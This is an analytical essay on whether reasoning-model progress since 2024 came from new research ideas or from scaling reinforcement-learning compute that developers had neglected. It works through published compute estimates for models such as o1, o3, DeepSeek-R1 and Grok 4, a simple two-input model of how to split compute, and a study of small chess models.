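# Reasoning-model gains since 2024: new ideas or the scaling of a neglected input?

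## What is the disagreement about?

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Over the following year, scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming rose steeply, and most leading developers released their own reasoning models. Few people dispute the gains, but observers disagree about what caused them. Some credit unusually productive research. Others hold that developers had a training method that worked, had used very little computing power on it, and then quickly used much more, an increase they can make only once.

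### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens more likely. The model gains broad knowledge and learns to write fluently. Until 2023, most of the progress came from this stage. OpenAI scaled it up about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

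Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This works best when results are easy to check, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The most instructive public example is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning problems to a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked it only to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded correct final answers and the right format, and did not grade the reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer,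 and it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it worked examples of either.

The written working is called a "chain of thought". Researchers knew before o1 that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" improves a model's answers. But models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, according to a primer on reasoning models by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. After models were trained with RL on checkable problems, longer working improved their answers predictably.

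Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses once to build the model, in pretraining and RL together. Inference compute is what the model uses each time it answers, so it grows with the length of the working and the number of users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, included two charts showing that accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of RL and with the time the model spent thinking. Both charts plotted compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from it. Outsiders could therefore see that more compute helped but not how much OpenAI had used.

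### From o1 to a standard stage of training

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% on average.

OpenAI announced the successor, o3, on 20 December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that the company had not explained how the model worked. The result that drew most attention was on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's collection of grid puzzles that people find easy and that a model cannot solve from memory. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute on its answers. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the benchmark's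 public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was also a different model.

In January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. It also published an account of how it had made the model, so outsiders could study the method. The bare procedure described above had produced a model whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further steps for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL, then trained the model on a selection of good outputs and on material unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a second round of RL.

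RL of this sort then became routine. At the end of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 the data supplier Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind and Meta, was working mostly on RL.

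### Two readings of the same gains

One view is that the gains came from new and unusually productive ideas. ARC Prize took this view within hours of the o3 announcement: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It pointed to scores on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI, which rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, despite an enormous increase in pretraining, and then jumped with o3. ARC Prize concluded that further progress would depend on new ideas. The limited success of earlier methods also supports this view. Researchers had long suspected that RL could improve the reasoning of language models, but according to Epoch AI's primer, earlier techniques, such as a systematic search through possible continuations, had brought only modest success. The primer calls the success of RL "a critical discovery". New ideas may also have contributed after o1. In a later essay,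 *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI judged that RL had probably become substantially more efficient in its use of compute since o1 and o3.

ARC Prize's argument is good evidence that more pretraining would not have produced o3. But we can't tell from it whether the step from o1 to o3 required another idea or only applying the same one at a larger scale, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its account of how o3 works was speculation.

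The scaling reading starts from that larger amount of RL. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains its clearest early statement. Amodei describes three ways in which models improve: developers can spend more on training, find efficiencies so that the same money buys a better model, or occasionally add a new kind of training, on which spending then grows from nothing. RL for reasoning was the latest new kind, so every company was still spending little on it. Raising the outlay from $0.1 million to $1 million was, Amodei wrote, "enough to get huge gains". Karpathy made a similar judgement looking back, in another passage that Willison reproduces. He says that most of the progress of 2025 came from laboratories "chewing through the overhang of this new stage", meaning improvement that developers could already afford but had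 not yet bought. He observed that models stayed about the same size while RL runs became much longer.

The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o. That would mean eighteen months of gains owed nothing to better pretraining. But the claim is uncertain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3 was built on a newer model, GPT-4.1, though one not much better than GPT-4o. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, we still wouldn't know how much of the gains came from more RL and how much from improvements in the way OpenAI did it.

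### Why a neglected input pays off once

Suppose a farm on poor soil spends $10,000 a year on seed, labour and machinery but only $100 on fertiliser, and every tenfold increase in fertiliser adds the same number of tonnes to the harvest. The first increase costs $900, less than a tenth of the farm's budget, and the harvest jumps. The second costs $9,000 and nearly doubles the budget. The third costs $90,000, which the farmer will probably not spend.

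Fertiliser works as well at the end of this story as it did at the beginning, but the farm can no longer get such a large gain for so little money. It could do so at first only because it had been spending so little on fertiliser. A neighbour who saw the first big harvest and didn't know about the fertiliser might credit the farmer's skill and expect another like it next year. On the scaling reading, people who credited the researchers for the improvement from o1 to o3 made the same mistake. In AI, raising RL compute from a very low level towards that of pretraining is called catch-up scaling.

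The example also leaves room for the ideas reading. Somebody had to discover that fertiliser works.

### What should happen once RL compute is no longer small

If catch-up scaling produced most of the gains, they should shrink when it ends. Epoch AI explained why in a 2025 article on how far reasoning training could scale. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and had announced the two models only months apart. No developer can keep up that pace for long, because once RL takes up a large part of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was then rising about fourfold a year. Epoch warned that progress in reasoning models might slow at that point. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was more definite. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, written in October 2025, he thought that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring another jump in reasoning,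 and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

If ideas produced most of the gains, improvement should continue after RL compute catches up, for as long as researchers keep finding better methods. Epoch AI allowed for this outcome in its article, since innovations in data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far. Redwood Research expected RL to use up the spare compute fairly soon but still thought far more algorithmic progress was possible.

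The two readings also have different implications for competition between companies. Amodei expected the period in which several firms could produce good reasoning models to be short, because a firm can compete on a small budget only while its rivals also spend little. If methods matter more than budgets, a firm with a better method should be able to compete with richer rivals for longer.

The pace of progress alone will not settle the matter, however. Even if the gains came from new ideas, progress could slow, because the discovery behind reasoning models may have been a single lucky find. If they came from scaling a neglected input, progress could still stay fast, provided developers find another such input just as this one runs out. The essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* makes a related point about AI in general, that a steady trend is the sum of many separate advances, each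 of which may look like a break with the trend to the people working on it.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasters want to know how much faster an AI company's models would improve if the company doubled its research effort. Nobody can run that experiment cleanly, so they compare past research effort with the progress that followed. The years since 2024 weigh heavily in this comparison because models improved so much. If research produced those gains, it looks highly productive, and more of it (from new staff or from AI systems that do research themselves) should bring much more progress. If much of the improvement came from a budget increase that developers cannot repeat, the same record implies a smaller return to research, which economists would express as a lower value of a parameter, r. A forecaster who gets the attribution wrong will carry the error into every estimate of what additional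 research can achieve.

### Mixed causes and other candidates

Most people who have looked closely at the question hold some mixture of the two views. Amodei's own scheme has room for both, since somebody must invent a new kind of training before anyone can underspend on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already had considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute for RL unlocked it. Of these, only the compute is a matter of scale. The balance may also have changed over time, with discovery plausibly accounting for more of the step from GPT-4o to o1, and scale for more of the step from o1 to o3. Redwood Research guesses that the second step came mostly from more "and possibly better" RL, but treats the share due to algorithms as an open question.

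Longer answers are another possible source of the gains. Ord argues that when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, RL by itself brought a modest improvement, and most of the gain came from the much longer chains of thought that RL made useful. Gains of that kind require more compute for every answer. For example, o3's rise from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI came from extra compute at the time of answering, with no change to the model.

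RL also needs environments, which are tasks that come with an automatic way of scoring attempts. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* attributes a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 to better environments. It is not obvious whether these count as new ideas or as scaling. Redwood Research suggests that it depends on how a company gets them. Environments that it buys, or pays large numbers of people to build, are rather like compute, because more money brings more of them and they can't be reduced to a few ideas that fit in a small amount of code. A clever program that generates environments automatically looks much more like research.

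## How much compute did reinforcement learning receive?

If the gains came from scaling a neglected input, RL must have started with very little compute. The relevant measure is the RL share, which is RL compute divided by the total compute for pretraining and RL. Most published estimates instead divide by pretraining compute alone. The two measures are close when RL compute is small, since RL equal to 10% of pretraining is a share of 9%. The gap widens as RL grows, and RL equal to pretraining is a share of 50%.

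Most leading developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models, as Epoch AI noted in a 2025 article on how far reasoning training could scale. The firmest figures come from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft, which published details of their training runs. There are mostly only hints about how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used.

### Counting the compute for one small model

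Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI worked out its RL compute from Microsoft's technical report. Training ran for 90 steps, and in each step the model made 8 attempts at each of 64 problems:

90 × 64 × 8 = 46,080 attempts

Epoch assumed that an average attempt was 10,000 tokens long, which gives about 460 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on one token takes 6 FLOP per parameter. Two of these go on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four on the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. So the whole stage took about

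6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% of the compute Microsoft used to pretrain the model. The least certain number in this estimate is the length of the attempts, which Epoch read off the middle of a chart. If the attempts were three times as long, the share would still be below 0.03%.

The rule of thumb comes from pretraining, where the text already exists. In RL the model must first write its attempts, which takes an extra forward pass for every token. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each attempt, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each of these passes. Adding both raises the total for Phi-4-reasoning to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The correction doesn't matter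 for a run this small, but it could for one that uses about as much compute as pretraining. Grading the attempts with another language model adds more compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that papers report total FLOP and how much of it went to writing attempts, scoring them and updating the model.

### DeepSeek-R1: an outside estimate and the company's own figure

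R1 is a more informative case because it performed about as well as o1. Soon after its release, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated its RL compute with the same kind of calculation. DeepSeek's charts showed about 8,000 training steps and an average response of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or attempts per question, so Erdil took 1,024 questions and 64 attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Erdil allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter because, with this model's design, generating text takes an unusual amount of arithmetic. His estimate was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time.

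DeepSeek had built R1 on its model V3, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $5.3 million on the same basis. RL therefore came to about 20% of pretraining, or roughly 17% of the two combined. At that share, another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied the total training cost by two and a half.

Erdil warned that the number of questions per step was his largest uncertainty, and that half as many would halve the estimate. Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek's own figure in September 2025, in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed R1 paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the company had not revealed the training cost before. According to the breakdown, which also appears in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek ran 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the version made with the bare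 procedure, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating the written examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

Without the examples, RL took 142,000 chip-hours, about 5% of Erdil's figure of 2.66 million for pretraining V3.

The two estimates conflict. Erdil predicted that the main RL phase would last seven or eight days, which was close to the actual duration of just over eight. But he expected DeepSeek to use the 2,048 chips of the pretraining run, and it used a quarter of that number. Even at the full speed that Erdil assumed for an H800, 101,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero would have yielded only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and no training run comes close to full speed. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining, both RL phases together took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and less if they ran less efficiently. DeepSeek's disclosure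 is self-reported, but it is specific about chips and hours, so I would use 5% rather than 20%.

The share reached even 5% partly because V3 was cheap. Leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model, according to Epoch AI. An RL run like R1's would have added about 1% to a pretraining cost of $30 million.

### Why similar amounts of RL can give different shares

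A model's RL share can be low because it received little RL or because its pretraining used a lot of compute. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, almost exactly as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed and estimated that the stage took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which it rounded to 10²³. This was less than 1% of the pretraining compute, because Nvidia had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much as V3's.

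Before RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. R1-Zero had no such help. Training on worked solutions takes little compute. DeepSeek's own set of about 800,000 examples for R1 contained some 4 billion tokens, against 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining. The RL that made it possible to produce the solutions took much more compute, and neither Nvidia's figure nor Microsoft's includes it. For this reason, Epoch doubted that the two models reveal much about those that advanced the frontier, such as o1 and o3. Phi-4-reasoning does show that a good reasoning model can need very little RL of its own if it can learn from another model's solutions.

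### What Amodei's figures establish

The best inside evidence on the closed developers is Amodei's essay of January 2025. He wrote that increasing RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He described RL spending as "small for all players" and called the moment a "crossover point" because a powerful new method was still early on its scaling curve. He added that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

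Amodei knew what Anthropic was spending. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so $1 million of RL would have added only a few per cent to that cost. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of about $284,000 for R1's RL, which falls between Amodei's two sums and supports his sense of scale.

But we can't learn any particular model's RL compute from this statement. Amodei named no models, and Epoch AI could not tell whether he meant real training runs or a hypothetical example. He reported no test scores for either sum, so nobody can check how large the gains were. He was presumably guessing at OpenAI's spending from what Anthropic had seen. The claim also suited his argument that R1 had been cheap to produce from V3 and gave no reason to relax American controls on chip exports.

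### From o1 to o3

Because OpenAI removed the numbers from its o1 charts, outsiders have to estimate o1's RL compute by comparison. Amodei thought that R1 and o1 were "at similar scale". If he was right, o1's RL took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 version of Ord's essay discussed above, uses about 10²⁵ FLOP as the pretraining compute of models in that generation, which would make RL about 2% of pretraining. Ord's own illustration uses 1% for the earliest reasoning models. The comparison with R1 is loose because o1 was probably a larger model, which requires more compute per token, and OpenAI may have used its compute more or less efficiently than DeepSeek did.

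In its April 2025 launch video for o3, OpenAI briefly showed a chart on which the finished o3 had ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the chart measured, but Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already solved around 25% of AIME problems. A model trained with that little compute in total, including pretraining, would have been very bad at competition mathematics.

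o3's RL used ten times as much compute as o1's, but o1's amount, though small, is unknown. If it was 1% or 2% of pretraining compute, o3's was 10% or 20%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed much higher in May 2025, writing that o3's RL run probably used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. That would put o1's RL at about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining. Greenblatt gave no derivation, and he wrote before DeepSeek disclosed how little R1 had cost. I find the lower range somewhat more likely, but nothing public rules out his figure.

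His guess weakens the scaling explanation less than it first seems to, because an RL run could match GPT-4's pretraining compute and still be small compared with what a company could afford in 2025. GPT-4 dated from early 2023, and companies had bought many chips since then. He also estimated that AI companies already had enough compute for about 30 times more RL than o3 had received.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Ord thinks it had another tenfold increase in RL compute over o3. He infers this from test results in which o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, and o1 had needed roughly three times as many to match o3. He may be right, but he assumes a fixed relation between RL compute and performance, so his estimate can't be used as evidence for that relation.

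### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart comparing the compute used for pretraining and RL. Ord reads the two bars as about equal, which would make RL about half of the total. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, released early that year.

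If both models had equally large pretraining runs, raising RL from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute increased its share of total training compute from 9% to 50% and slightly less than doubled the total. However, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article published soon after the launch, reports that training Grok 4 took more than ten times the processing power of training its predecessor. The article may have applied the tenfold figure for RL to training as a whole. It also notes that xAI had published neither a model card nor a description of how it built Grok 4. The main evidence that RL compute matched pretraining compute is the chart from the product launch.

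It is also unclear whether the bars count chip time or operations (FLOP). Chips spend more of their time idle in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining they process many tokens of existing text at once, but a model writing an attempt has to produce each token before it can start on the next. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and only 5% to 20% in RL. At the middle of both ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. If xAI's bars stood for chip time, RL's share of the FLOP would be about a third. Chip time better measures what RL cost xAI, but most published estimates for other models use FLOP.

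In November 2025 Ord thought that other large developers, namely OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had not quite reached parity but were probably close. He gave no figures for them.

### What developers have disclosed in 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trains its own coding models, called Composer. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the underlying model. If this is accurate, RL received more than half of the combined pretraining and RL compute. The article also mentions a twentyfold increase in RL on the same pretrained model.

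The article is a marketing firm's second-hand account. It also claims that frontier laboratories in general now use more compute for post-training than for pretraining, which Cursor's disclosure can't support. If the underlying model took little compute to pretrain, even a fairly modest RL run could use more, the reverse of the situation with Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

Outsiders don't know how much compute o1's RL training used, so they can't convert the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 into an absolute figure. They also don't know RL's share of the compute for GPT-5 or for Anthropic's and Google's models, or how much that share has risen since. In February 2026 Epoch AI still described the data on RL scaling as thin. Kantrowitz reported that month that Scale AI had shifted towards RL, which suggests that demand for training tasks had grown but gives little evidence of how many chips Scale AI's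 customers use. If any of the model developers published its chip-hours for pretraining and for RL, those figures would replace most of the guesswork.

### What the estimates leave out

All these figures cover only final training runs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each used most of their research and development compute for other work, such as experiments at various scales. DeepSeek's table leaves out the trials it ran on a 30-billion-parameter model before training R1-Zero. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute that work used.

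Counting experiments as well as final training runs might leave RL's share of compute about the same, because pretraining needs experiments too. But in 2024 RL for reasoning was new and pretraining was mature, so developers may well have run more experiments per hour of final training for RL than for pretraining. In that case, RL's share of their total compute was larger than its share of the compute for final runs.

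A small RL share in the final run is compatible with a large and expensive research effort. If a company spent $30 million on failed attempts before finding a method that worked, and the final RL run cost $1 million, someone who sees only the final run will conclude that the gain was almost free. On the ideas reading, however, the gain came from the $30 million of research.

A count of FLOP also omits the cost of environments, which companies pay for largely through wages and purchases. Redwood Research understood in May 2025 that the supply of useful environments, not chips, was limiting RL. If so, a company that wanted ten times as much RL might have had to obtain many more tasks first, and the increase would have cost more than the compute alone.

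### How small was the share, and for how long?

The table gives RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute, followed by the RL share. The ranges for o1 and o3 run from Ord's illustration to Greenblatt's guess, and are based on the assumption that both models' pretraining was about as large as GPT-4's.

| Model | Released | RL relative to pretraining | RL share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
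| o1 | 2024 | 1–10% | 1–9% | Guesses from outside OpenAI |
| R1 | January 2025 | about 5% | about 5% | DeepSeek's chip-hours; pretraining from Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | about 0.4% | about 0.4% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's report |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10–100% | 9–50% | Ten times o1 |
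| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | about 50% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | by May 2026 | over 100% | over 50% | Cursor, according to Digital Applied |

The scaling reading's premise, that reinforcement learning received a tiny share of compute, holds for the first reasoning models. The share was about 5% for R1 and very probably below 10% for o1, perhaps far below. The premise is doubtful for o3, and it is wrong for Grok 4 if xAI's chart is even roughly accurate.

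At the largest developers, RL seems to have remained a small share of training compute for about a year after the release of o1-preview in September 2024. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. R1's RL took somewhat more than 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶, about a thousand times as much. Epoch AI considered a pace of one tenfold increase every three to five months, which would close the gap in nine to fifteen months, between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. RL could remain a small share for longer at companies with less ambitious aims. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft could still produce a good reasoning model with an RL share below 0.01%, because it could train on solutions written by o3-mini. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra received about as much RL as R1, but its RL share was below 1%, mainly because its starting model had taken so much compute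 to pretrain.

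## Why can scaling a small input bring large gains at little cost?

A tenfold increase in RL can add little to the cost of training a model or multiply it several times, depending on how much RL the developer was already doing. Ord illustrates this with the step from o1 to o3. Suppose RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. If pretraining costs $100 million, the total rises from $101 million to $110 million, so the developer gets ten times as much RL for about 9% more money. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion, which is 5.5 times as much. After that, RL makes up nearly all of the cost, so each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by almost ten.

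Applying the same arithmetic to the whole period, Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had raised RL compute roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The estimate is rough because no developer has published its starting amount. If RL already accounts for half of that cost, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about half a million. Ord calculates that for xAI, an increase of that order would mean replacing every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five new data centres of the same size, then training until they had used five years' worth of the world's electricity.

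Whether the extra RL was worth the money depends on how much the developer would have gained by spending the same amount on more pretraining.

### A worked example with two inputs

The following example is illustrative, and its formula is much simpler than real training. Let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute, and suppose that

capability = a·ln(P) + b·ln(R), where a + b = 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of an input adds the same amount to capability, however large the input already is. The weights a and b set how much each input matters. They add up to 1, so doubling both inputs adds ln(2) to capability. We can therefore express any gain as the factor by which total compute would have to grow to produce it, with the split between inputs unchanged.

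To find the best split, fix the total at C and let s be the RL share. Then R = sC and P = (1 − s)C, and the formula becomes

capability = ln(C) + a·ln(1 − s) + b·ln(s)

Slightly raising s, RL's share of the budget, adds capability through RL at a rate of b/s and reduces the capability gained from pretraining at a rate of a/(1 − s). The best share makes the two rates equal, and solving b/s = a/(1 − s) gives s = b. A developer with these weights should therefore give RL a share of b, whatever its budget.

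We can estimate b from Ord's rough conversion, whose evidence the next section examines. He thinks a millionfold increase in RL compute brings about as much gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases and a hundredfold increase is two, so one tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three in RL. That gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. At the best split, RL receives a quarter of all training compute, or a third as much as pretraining.

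Now suppose a developer starts at some other share s and moves to the best one without spending any more in total. The move is worth as much as multiplying total compute by

(a / (1 − s))^a × (b / s)^b

For a starting share of 1%, this comes to (0.75/0.99)^0.75 × (0.25/0.01)^0.25, or about 0.81 × 2.24 = 1.8. The developer cuts pretraining by roughly a quarter, which gives the factor of 0.81, and does 25 times as much RL, which gives the factor of 2.24. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares and for b = 0.5, where a tenfold increase in RL has the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

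| Starting RL share | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.7 times | 50 times |
| 1% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 5% | 1.25 times | 2.3 times |
| 17% | 1.02 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.14 times | none |

The gain depends heavily on RL's starting share of training compute. At 1%, with b = 0.25, an extra unit of compute adds 33 times as much capability in RL as in pretraining. At the best split it adds the same in both, so moving compute between them gains nothing. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, moving to the best split from 0.01% is equivalent to about fifteen months of growth, from 1% to about five months, and from 17% to less than a week. A developer that starts at 50% is already past the best share and would gain by cutting RL back.

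The gain is also limited, and a developer can get it only once. After reaching the best balance between the two inputs, the developer can improve further only by increasing both together, at full price, or by finding better methods.

With b = 0.25, though, a tenfold increase in RL on top of unchanged pretraining is equivalent to only 1.8 times as much total compute, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "huge gains" from exactly such an increase. One explanation is that b differs between tasks. Ord's conversion concerns the kind of general capability that separated one GPT generation from the next, while the steepest gains since 2024 came in mathematics and programming, where RL probably counts for more. The table's last column shows how much the value of b matters. If b is 0.5 for competition mathematics, moving from a 1% RL share to the best share, which is then 50%, is equivalent to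 using five times as much compute.

### Why the formula cannot value the invention

The formula is wrong when R is zero. Since ln(R) is then minus infinity, a model with no RL would have no ability at all, and the first unit of RL compute would bring an infinite gain. But GPT-4o could already solve some AIME problems.

Replacing ln(R) with ln(1 + R/R₀), where R₀ is a small fixed amount of compute, makes the formula finite at R = 0. But the size of the gain from zero then depends on R₀, which nobody has measured, and a small enough R₀ makes that gain arbitrarily large.

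The repaired formula still depends on RL working. Before researchers had a method that reliably improved reasoning, adding RL compute brought little gain, so b and the best share were both close to zero. Developers who spent almost nothing on RL at that time were not neglecting it. A share of 0.01% became far too small only after the invention of such a method raised b. The formula can estimate what a developer gains by scaling up a method that works. It can't measure the value of the method itself, which is the part of the credit that belongs to new ideas under the ideas reading.

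### Varying both inputs in chess

Testing the formula properly means training many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL, which would cost far too much at the scale of leading models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on small models that play chess. Chess suits this test because records of human games are plentiful and a program can check every move in a puzzle against the correct solution.

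The researchers copied the usual stages of training. They pretrained each model to predict the next token in games from the website Lichess, using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on worked examples that listed several possible continuations before choosing one, a chess version of a chain of thought. In the RL stage, the model attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

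They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on budgets between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For the main comparison, they applied RL to models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, at different points in pretraining, for a total of 36 runs. Their count of RL compute includes the extra passes for writing attempts and for the frozen copy.

Pretraining loss predicted the result of RL very well. This loss is lower the better a model predicts human games it has not seen. Among models given the same amount of RL compute, those with lower loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly.

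Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by a roughly constant number of percentage points. Shen and colleagues refitted their equation four times, leaving out one model size each time, and found that ten times as many pretraining tokens increased this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Model size had a weaker effect.

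### How the chess models divided their compute best

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining leaves less compute for RL. At small budgets, the best results came from using nearly all the compute for pretraining, since extra RL could not make up for too little pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

To compare more splits than they could run, Shen and colleagues combined their findings in one equation. It predicts the score from pretraining loss plus an RL term that grows with the logarithm of RL compute. With it, they tested about 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model was. Scores changed little around the optimum, so a developer could choose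 a share well away from the best one and lose almost nothing in score.

The equation's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average for runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they left out every run of the largest size, the error rose to nearly 5 points, which is a reason for caution in extending the results to larger models.

These results agree with the two-input formula in several ways. The best RL share is well above zero and well below a half, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, and small departures from the best split hardly matter. The chess shares also happen to lie on either side of 25%, but I would give that little weight because the 25% figure comes from a rough conversion for language models, and extra pretraining data reduces the loss much faster in chess than in ordinary text. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their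 numbers as predictions for language models, and their largest budgets were about a million times smaller than the largest training runs of early 2025.

In the chess models, more pretraining made each step of RL more valuable, and the best share of the budget for RL rose as the budget grew. This contradicts the formula, in which a tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount however much pretraining came before it, so the best share never changes. If language models behave the same way as the chess models, scaling RL worked so well after 2024 partly because developers had already done an enormous amount of pretraining. Some of the gain credited to scaling RL would then be a delayed effect of pretraining.

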